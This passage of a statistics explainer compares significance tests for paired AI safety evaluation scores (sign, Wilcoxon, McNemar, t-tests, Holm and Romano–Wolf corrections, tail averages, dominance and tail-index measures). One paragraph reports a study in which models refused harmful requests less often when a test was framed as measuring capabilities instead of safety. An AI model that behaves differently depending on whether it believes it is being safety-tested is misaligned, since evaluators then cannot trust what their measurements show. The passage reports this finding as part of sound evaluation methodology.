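Ties can also be kept by giving half of them to each model, a method that Bian and colleagues trace to a 1946 paper by Dixon and Mood. On the 500 prompts, Model A would get 50 plus half of the 440 ties, or 270, which the analyst would compare with the number of heads expected in 500 coin tosses. The p-value rises from 0.0000002 to 0.08 because the calculation treats the 440 ties as random tosses, even though they were split evenly. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that dropping ties is always better than assigning them to the two sides at random.

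The *trinomial test*, which Bian and colleagues propose, treats a tie as a third possible outcome:

1. Subtract one count from the other. Here the difference is 50 − 10 = 40.
2. Estimate the chance of a tie from the data, which is 440/500 = 88%.
3. Assume that the remaining 12% splits equally, so each model has a 6% chance of scoring higher on any prompt.
4. Calculate how often 500 prompts with these chances would give a difference of 40 or more in either direction.

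The p-value is about 0.0000004, slightly larger than the sign test's. The variance of the difference under these assumptions is 500 × 12% = 60, so the large-sample version gives *z* = 40 / √60, the same as the large-sample McNemar test.

In large samples, Bian and colleagues' test has the same power as the sign test when the analyst estimates the tie rate from the data, as they recommend. Both tests then divide the same difference by the same standard error, so they reject the null hypothesis on the same data sets. This contradicts Bian and colleagues' claim that their test has more power in both small and large samples. Their proof compares formulas for the two tests' power and covers only cases where the power is below one half.

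The trinomial test does help in small samples, but the number of ties has little to do with it. Real Statistics' *Trinomial Test*, a page from a spreadsheet add-in, works through an example with ten observations, two of them ties, and a difference of 6. The other eight therefore split 7 to 1, as they did for the children with transplants. The trinomial p-value is 0.049, compared with 0.070 for the exact sign test. With 13 ties, as there were among the children, the trinomial p-value would be 0.050. The trinomial test helps mainly because it allows more possible p-values than the exact sign test, and the mid-p version of the sign test fixes the same problem more simply.

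Fagerland and colleagues also studied an exact test that keeps the ties without estimating how common they are. It calculates a p-value for every possible rate of disagreement and uses the largest, which is 0.035 for the children. The researchers found the mid-p version almost as good and much easier to calculate.

Whether to give ties any weight depends partly on why they occur. Bian and colleagues cite an argument that ties are uninformative when they reflect the thing being measured, but matter when they come from rounding. Two refusals that both score 0 are usually a real tie, but two answers rated 3 on a 1–5 scale may differ in ways the scale is too coarse to record. If many ties are of the second kind, a finer rubric would help more than a different test.

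### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test gives a difference of 0.1 the same weight as a difference of 1.0. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight, but only according to their rank. In the usual form of the Wilcoxon test, the analyst drops prompts where the models tie, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the differences that favor each model.

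On the 500 prompts, the fifty differences of 0.1 each get a rank of 25.5, the average of ranks 1 to 50. The ten differences of 1.0 each get a rank of 55.5, the average of ranks 51 to 60.

| | Prompts | Rank of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A scores higher | 50 | 25.5 | 1,275 |
| Model B scores higher | 10 | 55.5 | 555 |

If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, each total would average 915. The standard error is half the square root of the sum of the squared ranks, or 125.8. Model A's total is (1,275 − 915) / 125.8 = 2.9 standard errors above that average, which gives a p-value of 0.004. This is still evidence that Model A is worse, but it is weaker than the sign test's because each of Model B's failures counts about twice as much as each of Model A's.

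The totals also count pairs of prompts, classified by which model is worse when the two differences are averaged. The 60 untied prompts form 1,830 pairs, including each prompt paired with itself, and Model A is worse on average in 1,275 of them. Model B is worse on average in any pair that contains one failure by each model, because 1.0 outweighs 0.1. The signed-rank test therefore uses averages of two differences, while the sign test uses single differences and the t-test uses the average of all of them.

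### Ranking the zeros first

The usual form of the test drops the 440 ties before ranking. *Pratt's method* ranks them with the other differences and then drops them. The ties take ranks 1 to 440, so Model A's differences each get rank 465.5 and Model B's each get 495.5. The ranks add up to 23,275 for Model A and 4,955 for Model B. The *z* value rises from 2.9 to 5.0, and the p-value falls from 0.004 to 0.0000005.

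Pratt's method weights the same scores differently. With the zeros dropped, one of Model B's failures counts 2.2 times as much as one of Model A's. Pratt's method adds 440 to every rank, which reduces that ratio to 1.06. When most prompts are ties, Pratt's method is therefore almost the same as the sign test, which has a *z* of 5.2 here.

The two forms can disagree about which model is worse. In the table below, Model A's failures always score 0.1, Model B's always score 1.0, and the models never fail on the same prompt. Positive values of *z* mean that Model A looks worse.

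| Failures in 500 prompts | Sign test *z* | Pratt *z* | Zeros dropped *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A 50, Model B 10 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Model A 50, Model B 30 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| Model A 30, Model B 30 | 0 | −0.2 | −3.4 |

In the last row the models fail equally often, and only the version that drops zeros detects that Model B's failures are more severe. But this version doesn't test average harm. In the first row it indicates that Model A is worse, even though Model B has the higher average in all three rows.

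Analysts may choose between these methods without realising it, because SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, drops the zeros by default. Its "pratt" option uses Pratt's method, which the documentation describes as more conservative, although it gives a much smaller p-value on these data. The "zsplit" option ranks the zeros and gives half of their rank total to each side. On the 500 prompts, *z* is then about 3.1, because the zeros' ranks add to the standard error, much as splitting the ties weakens the sign test. Readers therefore cannot reproduce a result reported only as "a Wilcoxon test".

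### Why the differences need to be symmetric

The signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, as the online tutorial *wilcoxon signed rank test* explains. Under this hypothesis, a difference of +0.1 is as likely as −0.1, and +1.0 is as likely as −1.0. Each rank is then equally likely to go to either model, which the p-value calculation assumes.

Skewed harm scores can easily break this condition even when the models do the same average harm. In the earlier example where Model A's fifty failures score 0.2 each, the averages are equal. The ranks don't change, so the test still gives a *z* of 2.9 with the zeros dropped and 5.0 with Pratt's method. The small p-value shows that the differences aren't symmetric, but it isn't evidence of unequal average harm.

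Differences in real evaluations can be lopsided too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares how often a model refuses harmful requests when a test is framed as measuring capabilities or safety. Across 52 prompts with 50 answers each, the refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points lower on average with the capabilities framing. Without the 21 most influential prompts, the average gap on the other 31 was only 4.6 points, which implies an average of about 47 points on those 21. With such a long tail on one side, the centre that a signed-rank test detects can be far from the average.

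Symmetry is more plausible when an analyst compares two similar versions of the same model. If an update has no effect at all, the two versions are interchangeable on every prompt, and the score differences are symmetric even if the scores are skewed. The signed-rank test is then valid, but a significant result shows only that the update changed something.

### Which test to use

All the tests below use the same 500 pairs of scores.

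| Test | What it compares | Looks worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Which model does worse on more prompts | Model A | 0.0000002 |
| McNemar, threshold 0.5 | Which model exceeds 0.5 on more prompts | Model B | 0.002 |
| Wilcoxon, zeros dropped | Which model is usually worse when two differences are averaged | Model A | 0.004 |
| Wilcoxon, Pratt's method | Nearly the same as the sign test | Model A | 0.0000005 |
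| Paired t-test | Which model has the higher average harm | Model B | 0.12 |

The sign test suits ordinal ratings on shared prompts when nobody can justify severity weights. It needs only a judgement of which answer is worse, so it would work even if graders compared the two answers directly instead of scoring them.

McNemar's test is better when one level of harm matters more than the rest, such as the point at which instructions become usable. The analyst should fix that threshold in advance, use the mid-p version when the models disagree on few prompts, and publish the number of disagreements in each direction. Readers can then recalculate the p-value and the interval from those two counts and the total number of prompts.

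The trinomial test is also valid, but with hundreds of prompts it adds almost nothing to the sign test.

The signed-rank test is harder to justify for harm scores because it ranks the sizes of the differences between paired scores, and an ordinal scale doesn't define those sizes. If the scale supports such comparisons, the analyst can usually average the scores and compare the means. The signed-rank test works best on graded scores with few ties and roughly symmetric differences, but harm scores rarely meet these conditions when most answers are harmless.

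## False positives and power of the tests in published trials

Search engine researchers have evaluated these statistical tests for decades, using data much like a safety evaluation's. Two systems answer the same queries, each answer gets a score, and the scores are usually skewed. To measure a test's false-positive rate, researchers have to create cases in which the two systems do not differ. The published trials do this in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement among their results.

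### Trials on search engines

*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) traces the debate back to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval. Van Rijsbergen preferred the sign test because search scores violate the assumptions of the t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Few researchers followed this advice. In a survey that Urbano and colleagues cite, about 65% of papers used the t-test and 25% the Wilcoxon test.

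Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, argued that researchers should stop using the sign and Wilcoxon tests to compare means. In one of their examples, two search engines had average scores of 0.258 and 0.206 over 50 queries, and the better one won on 29 queries. Three tests of the mean gave similar p-values (0.011 for a bootstrap test, 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.015 for the paired t-test). The Wilcoxon test gave 0.056. The sign test gave 0.32 because 29 wins out of 50 is close to an even split.

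They then ran the tests on 18,820 pairs of systems and set aside the pairs whose difference was overwhelmingly significant on every test. On the remaining 11,986 pairs, p-values typically differed from the permutation test's by 0.007 for the t-test, 0.15 for the Wilcoxon test, and 0.26 for the sign test.

Smucker and colleagues conclude that a test should use the same statistic that the researcher reports. They make an exception for the sign test when a grader can say only which answer is better, not by how much. Ordinal harm ratings have the same limitation. Because nobody knows which of the real systems they compared truly differ, they counted a "false alarm" whenever another test was significant and the permutation test was not. This count measures disagreement with a test of means rather than a false-positive rate.

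Urbano and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the scores. For each pair of real search engines they used, they fitted a statistical model of how each engine's scores were distributed and how the two engines' scores were related. They could then draw scores from the model for any number of new queries. To create cases with no difference, they gave both engines the same score distribution, which makes the means equal. The full trial produced more than 500 million p-values.

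With 50 queries and the usual 5% threshold, the t-test and the permutation test had a false-positive rate of 5%. The bootstrap test's rate was 5.9% and improved with more queries. The Wilcoxon and sign tests produced too many false positives on most measures of search quality, and their rates got worse with more queries. The sign test also had the least power, while the other tests had similar power.

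### Why another group found the opposite

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019) also simulated data with a known answer in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They found that the sign and Wilcoxon tests controlled false positives well and had more power than the t-test and permutation test. A follow-up, *Testing the Tests* (2021), recommends the Wilcoxon test as the standard.

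Urbano's group simulated new queries for a fixed set of systems, while Parapar's group simulated new search results for a fixed set of queries. Urbano's design is closer to the problem here, because a safety evaluator mainly wants to know whether a result would hold on new prompts.

Parapar's group objected that the rival simulation used families of distributions that suited the t-test. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, checked this and found that the t-test did about equally well with every family. The results depended instead on whether the differences between the two systems' scores were skewed. Only one of the 11 ways of linking the two systems allowed skewed differences, and with it the Wilcoxon test's false-positive rate was 15.2% when systems were scored by average precision, a common measure of search quality. Most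 of the simulated differences had no skew, so if anything the rival simulation had favoured the Wilcoxon test.

Two models with the same score distribution can have skewed differences. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt. One model scores 0, 0.5 and 1 on them, and the other scores 0.5, 1 and 0. Both have the same mean, but the second model scores 0.5 higher on two thirds of the prompts and 1 lower on the other third. With enough prompts, a sign test will give a significant result against the second model because it scores higher on most prompts, even though the two models' average harm is the same.

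### Large samples make the Mann–Whitney problem worse

For separate sets of prompts, the clearest trial is in a 2012 medical statistics paper, *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*. It simulated pairs of skewed distributions that had the same mean, median and skewness but standard deviations that differed by 5% to 50%. The paper ran each comparison 10,000 times with between 10 and 1,000 observations per group, using the version of the t-test that allows unequal variances.

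The table gives the share of significant results for one family of distributions, with 1,000 observations per group and standard deviations that differ by 10%.

| Skewness | Mann–Whitney | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 39.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 4.9% |

The Mann–Whitney test's false positive rate is furthest from 5% on the most skewed data, where analysts are most likely to choose the test. Averaged over all the differences in spread and levels of skewness for this family, the rate also rose with sample size, from 9.5% with 10 observations per group to 74.7% with 1,000, while the t-test's rate rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

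These are false positives only if the analyst wants to compare means or medians. At a skewness of 3, a value from one distribution had a 56% chance of being lower than a value from the other, and the Mann–Whitney test detected that difference.

The paper concludes that large studies should use t-tests even for heavily skewed data. Yet between 1978–79 and 2004–05, the share of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles using t-tests fell from 44% to 26%, and the share using non-parametric tests, such as rank tests, rose from 11% to 27%. Over a similar period, the median study size in two other leading journals grew from fewer than 40 people to more than 3,000.

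The t-test performed better here than an analyst should expect on harm scores. Both groups had the same skewness and the same number of observations, so most of the skew cancelled in the difference between their means.

### Arawjo's trial on AI evaluation scores

Arawjo ran the paired tests on simulated AI evaluations with 20 to 100 items and on samples from real benchmark results. These are the results for scores between 0 and 1.

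| Test | False positives, simulated | Power, simulated | False positives, real | Power, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 54% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Paired t | 4.9% | 54% | 4.7% | 73% |
| Sign | 3.2% | 44% | 2.8% | 64% |

The exact sign test is conservative because it can produce only certain p-values. This lowers its power, as does ignoring the sizes of the differences.

Although the t-test did at least as well in this table, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for ratings and fractional scores because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, doesn't assume a particular distribution and is already familiar to researchers. The first reason hardly applies to 500 prompts. The second is true, but using the Wilcoxon test to compare means still requires the differences to be symmetric.

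Arawjo's trial couldn't show what happens without that symmetry. In the simulated cases with no difference, both models' scores had the same distribution, and nothing in the description suggests that the dependence between them was asymmetric. In the real data, randomly swapping scores made a difference of +0.3 exactly as likely as −0.3.

The earlier example with equal average harm lacks this symmetry. In it, Model A scores 0.2 on one prompt in ten, and Model B scores 1.0 on one in fifty. Suppose these are the true rates, the models never fail on the same prompt, and evaluators run many evaluations of 500 prompts each. The sign test would be significant in more than 99% of the evaluations, the Wilcoxon test with zeros dropped in nearly 80%, and the paired t-test in about 6%.

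For yes/no scores, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Its false-positive rate was 1.9% and its power was 33%, compared with 1.0% and 28% for the exact version. The Wilcoxon test had slightly more power, at 35%, but it disagreed with the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often. An analyst who used the Wilcoxon test with that interval could report a significant p-value next to an interval that includes zero.

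### How many prompts each test needs

Evaluators can estimate how many prompts a test needs before they run it. By convention, they aim for 80% power. For a paired t-test, the number of prompts is about

*n* = 7.85 × Var(*b* − *a*) / (difference in means)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the estimate will be significant 80% of the time.

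In the 500-prompt data set, the variance of the differences is 0.0209 and the difference in means is 0.01, so the formula gives about 1,600 prompts. With 500, the t-test had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting that Model B does more harm on average. Its p-value of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence that the averages are similar.

The sign test and McNemar's test depend on the number of prompts where the models disagree. If a share *q* of those disagreements go against one model, the number needed is about

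(1.96 + 1.68 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (2*q* − 1)².

Dividing this by the share of all prompts on which the models disagree gives the number of prompts.

| Split of disagreements | Disagreements needed | Prompts if models disagree on 12% | Prompts if models disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 194 | 1,620 | 19,400 |
| 75–25 | 29 | 240 | 2,900 |
| 83–17 | 15 | 125 | 1,500 |
| 90–10 | 10 | 80 | 1,000 |

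The invented models disagree on 12% of prompts, and those disagreements split 50 to 10, which matches the 83–17 row. Two versions of one model may disagree on only 1% of prompts, so evaluators need far more prompts to compare them this way. The formula is approximate, and the exact tests can require a few more disagreements when the numbers are this small.

The next table applies the same reasoning to each test, assuming that the 500 prompts reflect the true rates.

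| Test | What it would detect | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Model A does worse on more prompts | 125 |
| Mann–Whitney, separate prompts | Model A tends to score higher | 135 per model |
| McNemar, exact, threshold 0.5 | Model B exceeds 0.5 on more prompts | 400 |
| Wilcoxon, zeros dropped | Model A is usually worse when two differences are averaged | 500 |
| Paired t | Model B has higher average harm | 1,600 |

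The Mann–Whitney figure comes from comparing the two failure rates, which gives nearly the same result here. The Wilcoxon test has no simple formula for data like these, so evaluators usually have to simulate it.

The sign test needs the fewest prompts, but that alone isn't a good reason to choose it, because it doesn't test average harm. When scores are yes/no, the mean is the failure rate, so the t-test and McNemar's test both compare failure rates and need about the same number of prompts.

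These estimates depend on guesses about rare answers. If Model B failed on 3% of prompts instead of 2%, the t-test would need about 600 prompts instead of 1,600. A pilot run of 500 prompts could easily produce either rate. Evaluators should therefore try several plausible failure rates and plan for the least favourable one they have the resources to test. They should also count only independent prompts, not repeated answers to the same prompt.

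When a test has low power, its significant results can also be in the wrong direction. In simulations by Urbano and colleagues, a t-test on 50 queries detected a difference of 0.01 in average precision only 9.5% of the time. In 7.3% of those significant results, the worse system appeared better.

### Comparing many models or kinds of harm

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* that most of this research covers comparisons between two systems. But safety reports often compare several models on many kinds of harm. If two models are equally safe on 16 kinds of harm and an analyst runs an independent test on each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests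 is called the *family-wise error rate*.

The simplest fix, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's method* is never less powerful and also works however the tests are related:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large. Only those before it are significant.

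Suppose tests on four kinds of harm give p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Their thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant. The Bonferroni correction would compare all four with 0.0125, and only the first would be significant.

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce power. With 16 kinds of harm, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0031, and a t-test then needs about 1.8 times as many prompts for the same power. An exact sign test needs at least ten disagreements, all in the same direction. That is hard to reach in a category with about 31 prompts, so an analyst may do better to name one or two main comparisons in advance.

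*Shaffer's method* improves on Holm's when the tests compare several models with each other. If Models X and Y have different means, Model Z can't have the same mean as both. So once one of the three comparisons is significant, at most one of the other two pairs can have equal means, and the analyst can compare the second p-value with 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.025. This doesn't help when the tests cover separate kinds of harm, because a difference in one kind doesn't rule out equal means in another.

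It can also fail for the sign test. Suppose three models rank Y, X, Z from highest to lowest harm score on half the prompts and X, Z, Y on the other half. X and Y each score higher than the other on half the prompts, as do Y and Z, but X always scores higher than Z. Analysts using sign tests should therefore keep to Holm's method.

The *Romano–Wolf method* uses the correlation between comparisons on shared prompts. In its bootstrap form, the analyst resamples whole prompts, keeping all the models' scores on a prompt together. For each resample, the analyst measures how far each difference in means is from its observed value, in standard errors, and records the largest distance. An observed difference is significant if its size in standard errors is larger than 95% of these maximums. The analyst then removes the significant comparisons and repeats the process with the rest.

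Arawjo compared these methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 models. Power here means how often the best model differed significantly from every other model.

| Method | Family-wise error, fractional scores | Power, fractional scores | Family-wise error, yes/no | Power, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
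| Friedman–Nemenyi | 1.9% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The first three are so close that the choice rarely matters. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for smaller samples. For yes/no scores, Arawjo also prefers Shaffer's if any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, because Romano–Wolf can then produce too many false positives. Safe models often have fewer than five failures, so this exception will often apply to harm scores.

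For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the *Šidák correction*, which widens each interval so that there should be a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. With 16 independent comparisons, each becomes a 99.7% interval.

The *Friedman test* compares three or more models at once. The analyst ranks the models on each prompt, averages each model's ranks across prompts, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. With only two models, it is the same as the large-sample sign test, so it also ignores how much more harmful one model's response is than the other's.

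Suppose Model C scores 0 on all 500 shared prompts. The average ranks are 2.09 for Model A, 1.97 for Model B and 1.94 for Model C, with higher ranks meaning more harm. The Friedman test, corrected for ties, gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Model A looks worst even though Model B has twice Model A's average harm.

Analysts often follow the Friedman test with the *Nemenyi test* to find out which models differ. Two models differ significantly on this test only if the gap between their average ranks reaches a minimum size, which is 0.148 for three models and 500 prompts. Models A and B are only 0.12 apart, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference, although the sign test's p-value for the same pair is 0.0000002. The usual Nemenyi formula assumes that there are no ties, which probably explains the test's very low power on yes/no scores in Arawjo's trial. When most scores are zero,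 pairwise sign tests with Holm's correction are a better follow-up to the Friedman test.

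## Comparing the rare worst answers

An analyst who mainly wants to know which model's worst answers are worse can directly compare the two models' highest scores, although this comparison depends on only a few answers. Neither an average nor a rank test suits this purpose. In an average, many mild answers can outweigh one severe answer, and the result of a rank test depends little on how severe the worst answers are.

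### Quantiles and tail averages

A *quantile* is a cut-off in the sorted scores. For example, the 95th percentile is the lowest score for which at least 95% of the answers score the same or lower. A tail average instead takes the mean of all of a model's highest scores.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of the worst 2% (10 prompts) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
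| Average of the worst 5% (25 prompts) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of the worst 10% (50 prompts) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of all 500 prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two percentiles rank the models in opposite orders because each depends on a single point in the sorted list. Model B's 95th percentile would stay at 0 even if the model's ten harmful answers were a thousand times worse. The tail averages include those answers, and Model B has the higher tail average at every level.

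Resampling the 500 prompts gives an interval of 0.4 to 1.0 for the average score of Model B's worst 2% of answers, and 0.3 to 0.9 for the difference between the models. The difference is clear, although the t-test on the overall averages gave a p-value of 0.12. If Model B had given five severe answers instead of ten, its overall average would have equalled Model A's, but the average of its worst 2% would still have been 0.5, compared with 0.1 for Model A.

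The analyst has to choose the 2% cutoff before seeing the scores, because here it happens to match Model B's failure rate exactly. The bootstrap gives Model A's tail average an interval of zero width, since almost every resample contains at least ten answers scoring 0.1 and none scoring more. But by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of Model A's answers could be severe, which would raise its tail average to as much as 0.37.

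### Eleven models and their 45 worst prompts

In SHARP, Abhishek and colleagues compare their eleven models mainly by the tail average over the worst 5% of the 901 shared prompts, which is about 45 prompts per model. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The final number takes four steps:

1. For each of four kinds of harm (bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information), combine the three graders' scores with a formula that leans towards the harshest. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 become 0.78, although their mean is 0.33.
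2. Combine the four results into one harm score, *H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄).
3. Convert *H* to the logarithmic scale, −log(1 − *H*).
4. Average the converted scores over the model's worst 5% of prompts.

The last column below gives the average ranks from a Friedman test on the same scores, with 1 the least harmful.

| Model | Mean | Tail average (95% interval) | Average rank |
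|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) | 4.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) | 5.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) | 5.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) | 5.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) | 6.39 |
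| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) | 6.62 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) | 7.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) | 8.27 |

The mean and the tail average put 54 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, although Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide the worst behaviour. The exception is the pair of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper also gives gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a decision that flips, but they come seventh and eighth on both measures.

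To test the differences in tail averages, Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. They also ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on the same data, and 48 pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction.

The Wilcoxon test separated more pairs even though only its results were corrected for multiple comparisons. It uses all 901 prompts, while a tail average depends mostly on about 45. But the extra differences it found aren't evidence about the worst answers. A comparison based on rank order can disagree with one based on the tail. Mistral Large has a less harmful average rank than DeepSeek Chat, although its mean and tail average are both slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same average rank, although Gemini's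 mean is a quarter higher.

### Whether the one reversal is real

In the reversed pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean is 0.014 lower than the other model's, and its tail average is 0.283 higher. The models' separate intervals overlap on both measures, but because the models answered the same prompts, this overlap doesn't establish whether they differ. Abhishek and colleagues publish paired intervals for six close pairs, but not for this one.

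As a rough check, the published separate intervals imply standard errors of about 0.17 for Gemini's tail average and 0.24 for Claude's. If the two estimates were uncorrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.30, about the size of the observed gap. The gap would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.8. In the six pairs with published intervals, the implied correlation is never above about 0.2, probably because different models do worst on different prompts. The difference in tail averages is therefore very unlikely to be statistically significant.

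The evidence for a difference in means is even weaker. The difference is about 0.3 standard errors assuming no correlation, and it would need a correlation of about 0.98 to be significant. The reversal may be real, but these data don't establish either of the two differences that make it up.

### How the log scale stretches the tail

Abhishek and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because *H* bunches up near 1. On the original scale, ten of the eleven tail averages lie between 0.962 and 0.998. This bunching hides some real differences in the grades. If the grades for all four kinds of harm rise from 0.7 to 0.8, *H* rises only from 0.992 to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises from 4.8 to 6.4.

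However, this stretching has no limit. Moving *H* from 0 to 0.9 adds 2.3 to the logarithmic score, and so does moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 or from 0.99 to 0.999. An *H* of exactly 1 would make the logarithmic score infinite, so the formula adds 0.000001 before taking the logarithm. Raising one kind of harm from 0.9 to 1 then adds 11.5, which is more than any tail average in the table. With a constant of 0.001, it would add only 4.6. An arbitrary constant therefore sets the weight of the very worst answers, as it did in the t-tests on logged scores.

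The multiplication in step 2 has a related problem, because it can count one offensive answer several times if that answer scores highly on all four kinds of harm. Abhishek and colleagues report that the four scores are strongly correlated across all prompts (0.64 to 0.89 on average, depending on the model) but much less correlated in the worst 5% (0.01 to 0.48). They take this as support for the formula. But selecting prompts by their total score tends to lower the correlation between the parts of that total, so the drop is weak evidence that the harms are separate.

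The order of the models is more robust than the size of the gaps between them. Averaging over the worst 10% or 2.5% of answers instead of 5% swaps only one pair, and leaving out any one grader swaps at most three pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tail average is slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on the original scale too (0.965 against 0.962), so taking logarithms didn't cause that reversal.

### Comparing every tail level at once

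Instead of choosing between the worst 2% and the worst 5%, an analyst can compare the models' tail averages at every level, from the single worst answer to the whole data set. If one model's average is never higher than the other's, that model has *second-order stochastic dominance*, as Model A does over Model B.

Suppose an analyst believes that each step up the harm scale does at least as much extra damage as the step before. That analyst should prefer the dominant model, whatever the exact severity weights. For the invented models, this belief implies that one answer scoring 1.0 is at least as bad as ten scoring 0.1, well above the break-even point of five.

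*First-order* dominance is stricter. It requires one model to have no more answers above any given threshold than the other, which makes that model preferable under any weights that increase with severity. Neither invented model meets this requirement, because Model A has more answers above 0 and Model B has more above 0.5.

Real models often fall just short of dominance, and *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) measures how far short. For first-order dominance, the analyst sorts both models' scores, subtracts one list from the other and squares the differences. The *violation ratio* is the share of the squared total that comes from places where the supposedly safer model scores worse. Model B is worse by 0.9 in the top ten places, contributing 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. Model A is worse by 0.1 in the next forty, contributing 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The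 violation ratio for Model A being safer is therefore 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%. Without the squaring it would be 31%, so the ratio already gives large differences extra weight.

The test then uses a bootstrap to estimate the standard error and checks whether the ratio is below a limit chosen in advance. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 8%, 25% and 40%. To rank several models, they also compared each model's average ratio against all the others, which removes the need for a limit.

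They applied this to 12 models' answers to instructions, where higher scores were better. Google's Flan-T5 ranked near last on their measures but sixth by *mean win rate*, which, like the sign test, counts how often a model beats the others and ignores by how much. In a second trial, five models each wrote about 200,000 continuations of toxic and harmless text, and first- and second-order rankings mostly agreed. Changing what the grader saw affected the rankings more. Falcon 40B ranked fourth of five when the grader saw only the continuation and second when it also saw the prompt.

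The theory behind the test assumes that scores vary smoothly, which rules out many exact zeros, so its p-values are only approximate for most harm scores. Strict second-order dominance also requires a lower average, because the last tail level is the whole data set. The evidence that Model A dominates Model B therefore can't be stronger than the weak evidence that Model A has a lower average.

### Whether the shape of the tail adds anything

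Two models could have the same mean and tail average while one has a small chance of something far worse. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, describes this with a *tail index*, ξ. Above a high threshold, the chance that a score exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is approximately

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. If ξ is positive, extreme scores die away slowly. If it is negative, there is a maximum score. At zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve.

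Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index can distinguish models that have similar means and tail averages. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations. Zhou set the criteria before the main runs. Two models' means and tail averages had to be within fixed limits of each other, and their tail indices had to differ by more than 0.10, with intervals that did not overlap.

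No pair out of six passed. Three apparent findings disappeared along the way:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009.
- The raw toxicity scores gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. The classifier's scores stop at 1, and the formula fitted them badly. After a log-odds conversion, the indices at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0.
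- With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139. The difference did not hold at neighbouring thresholds.

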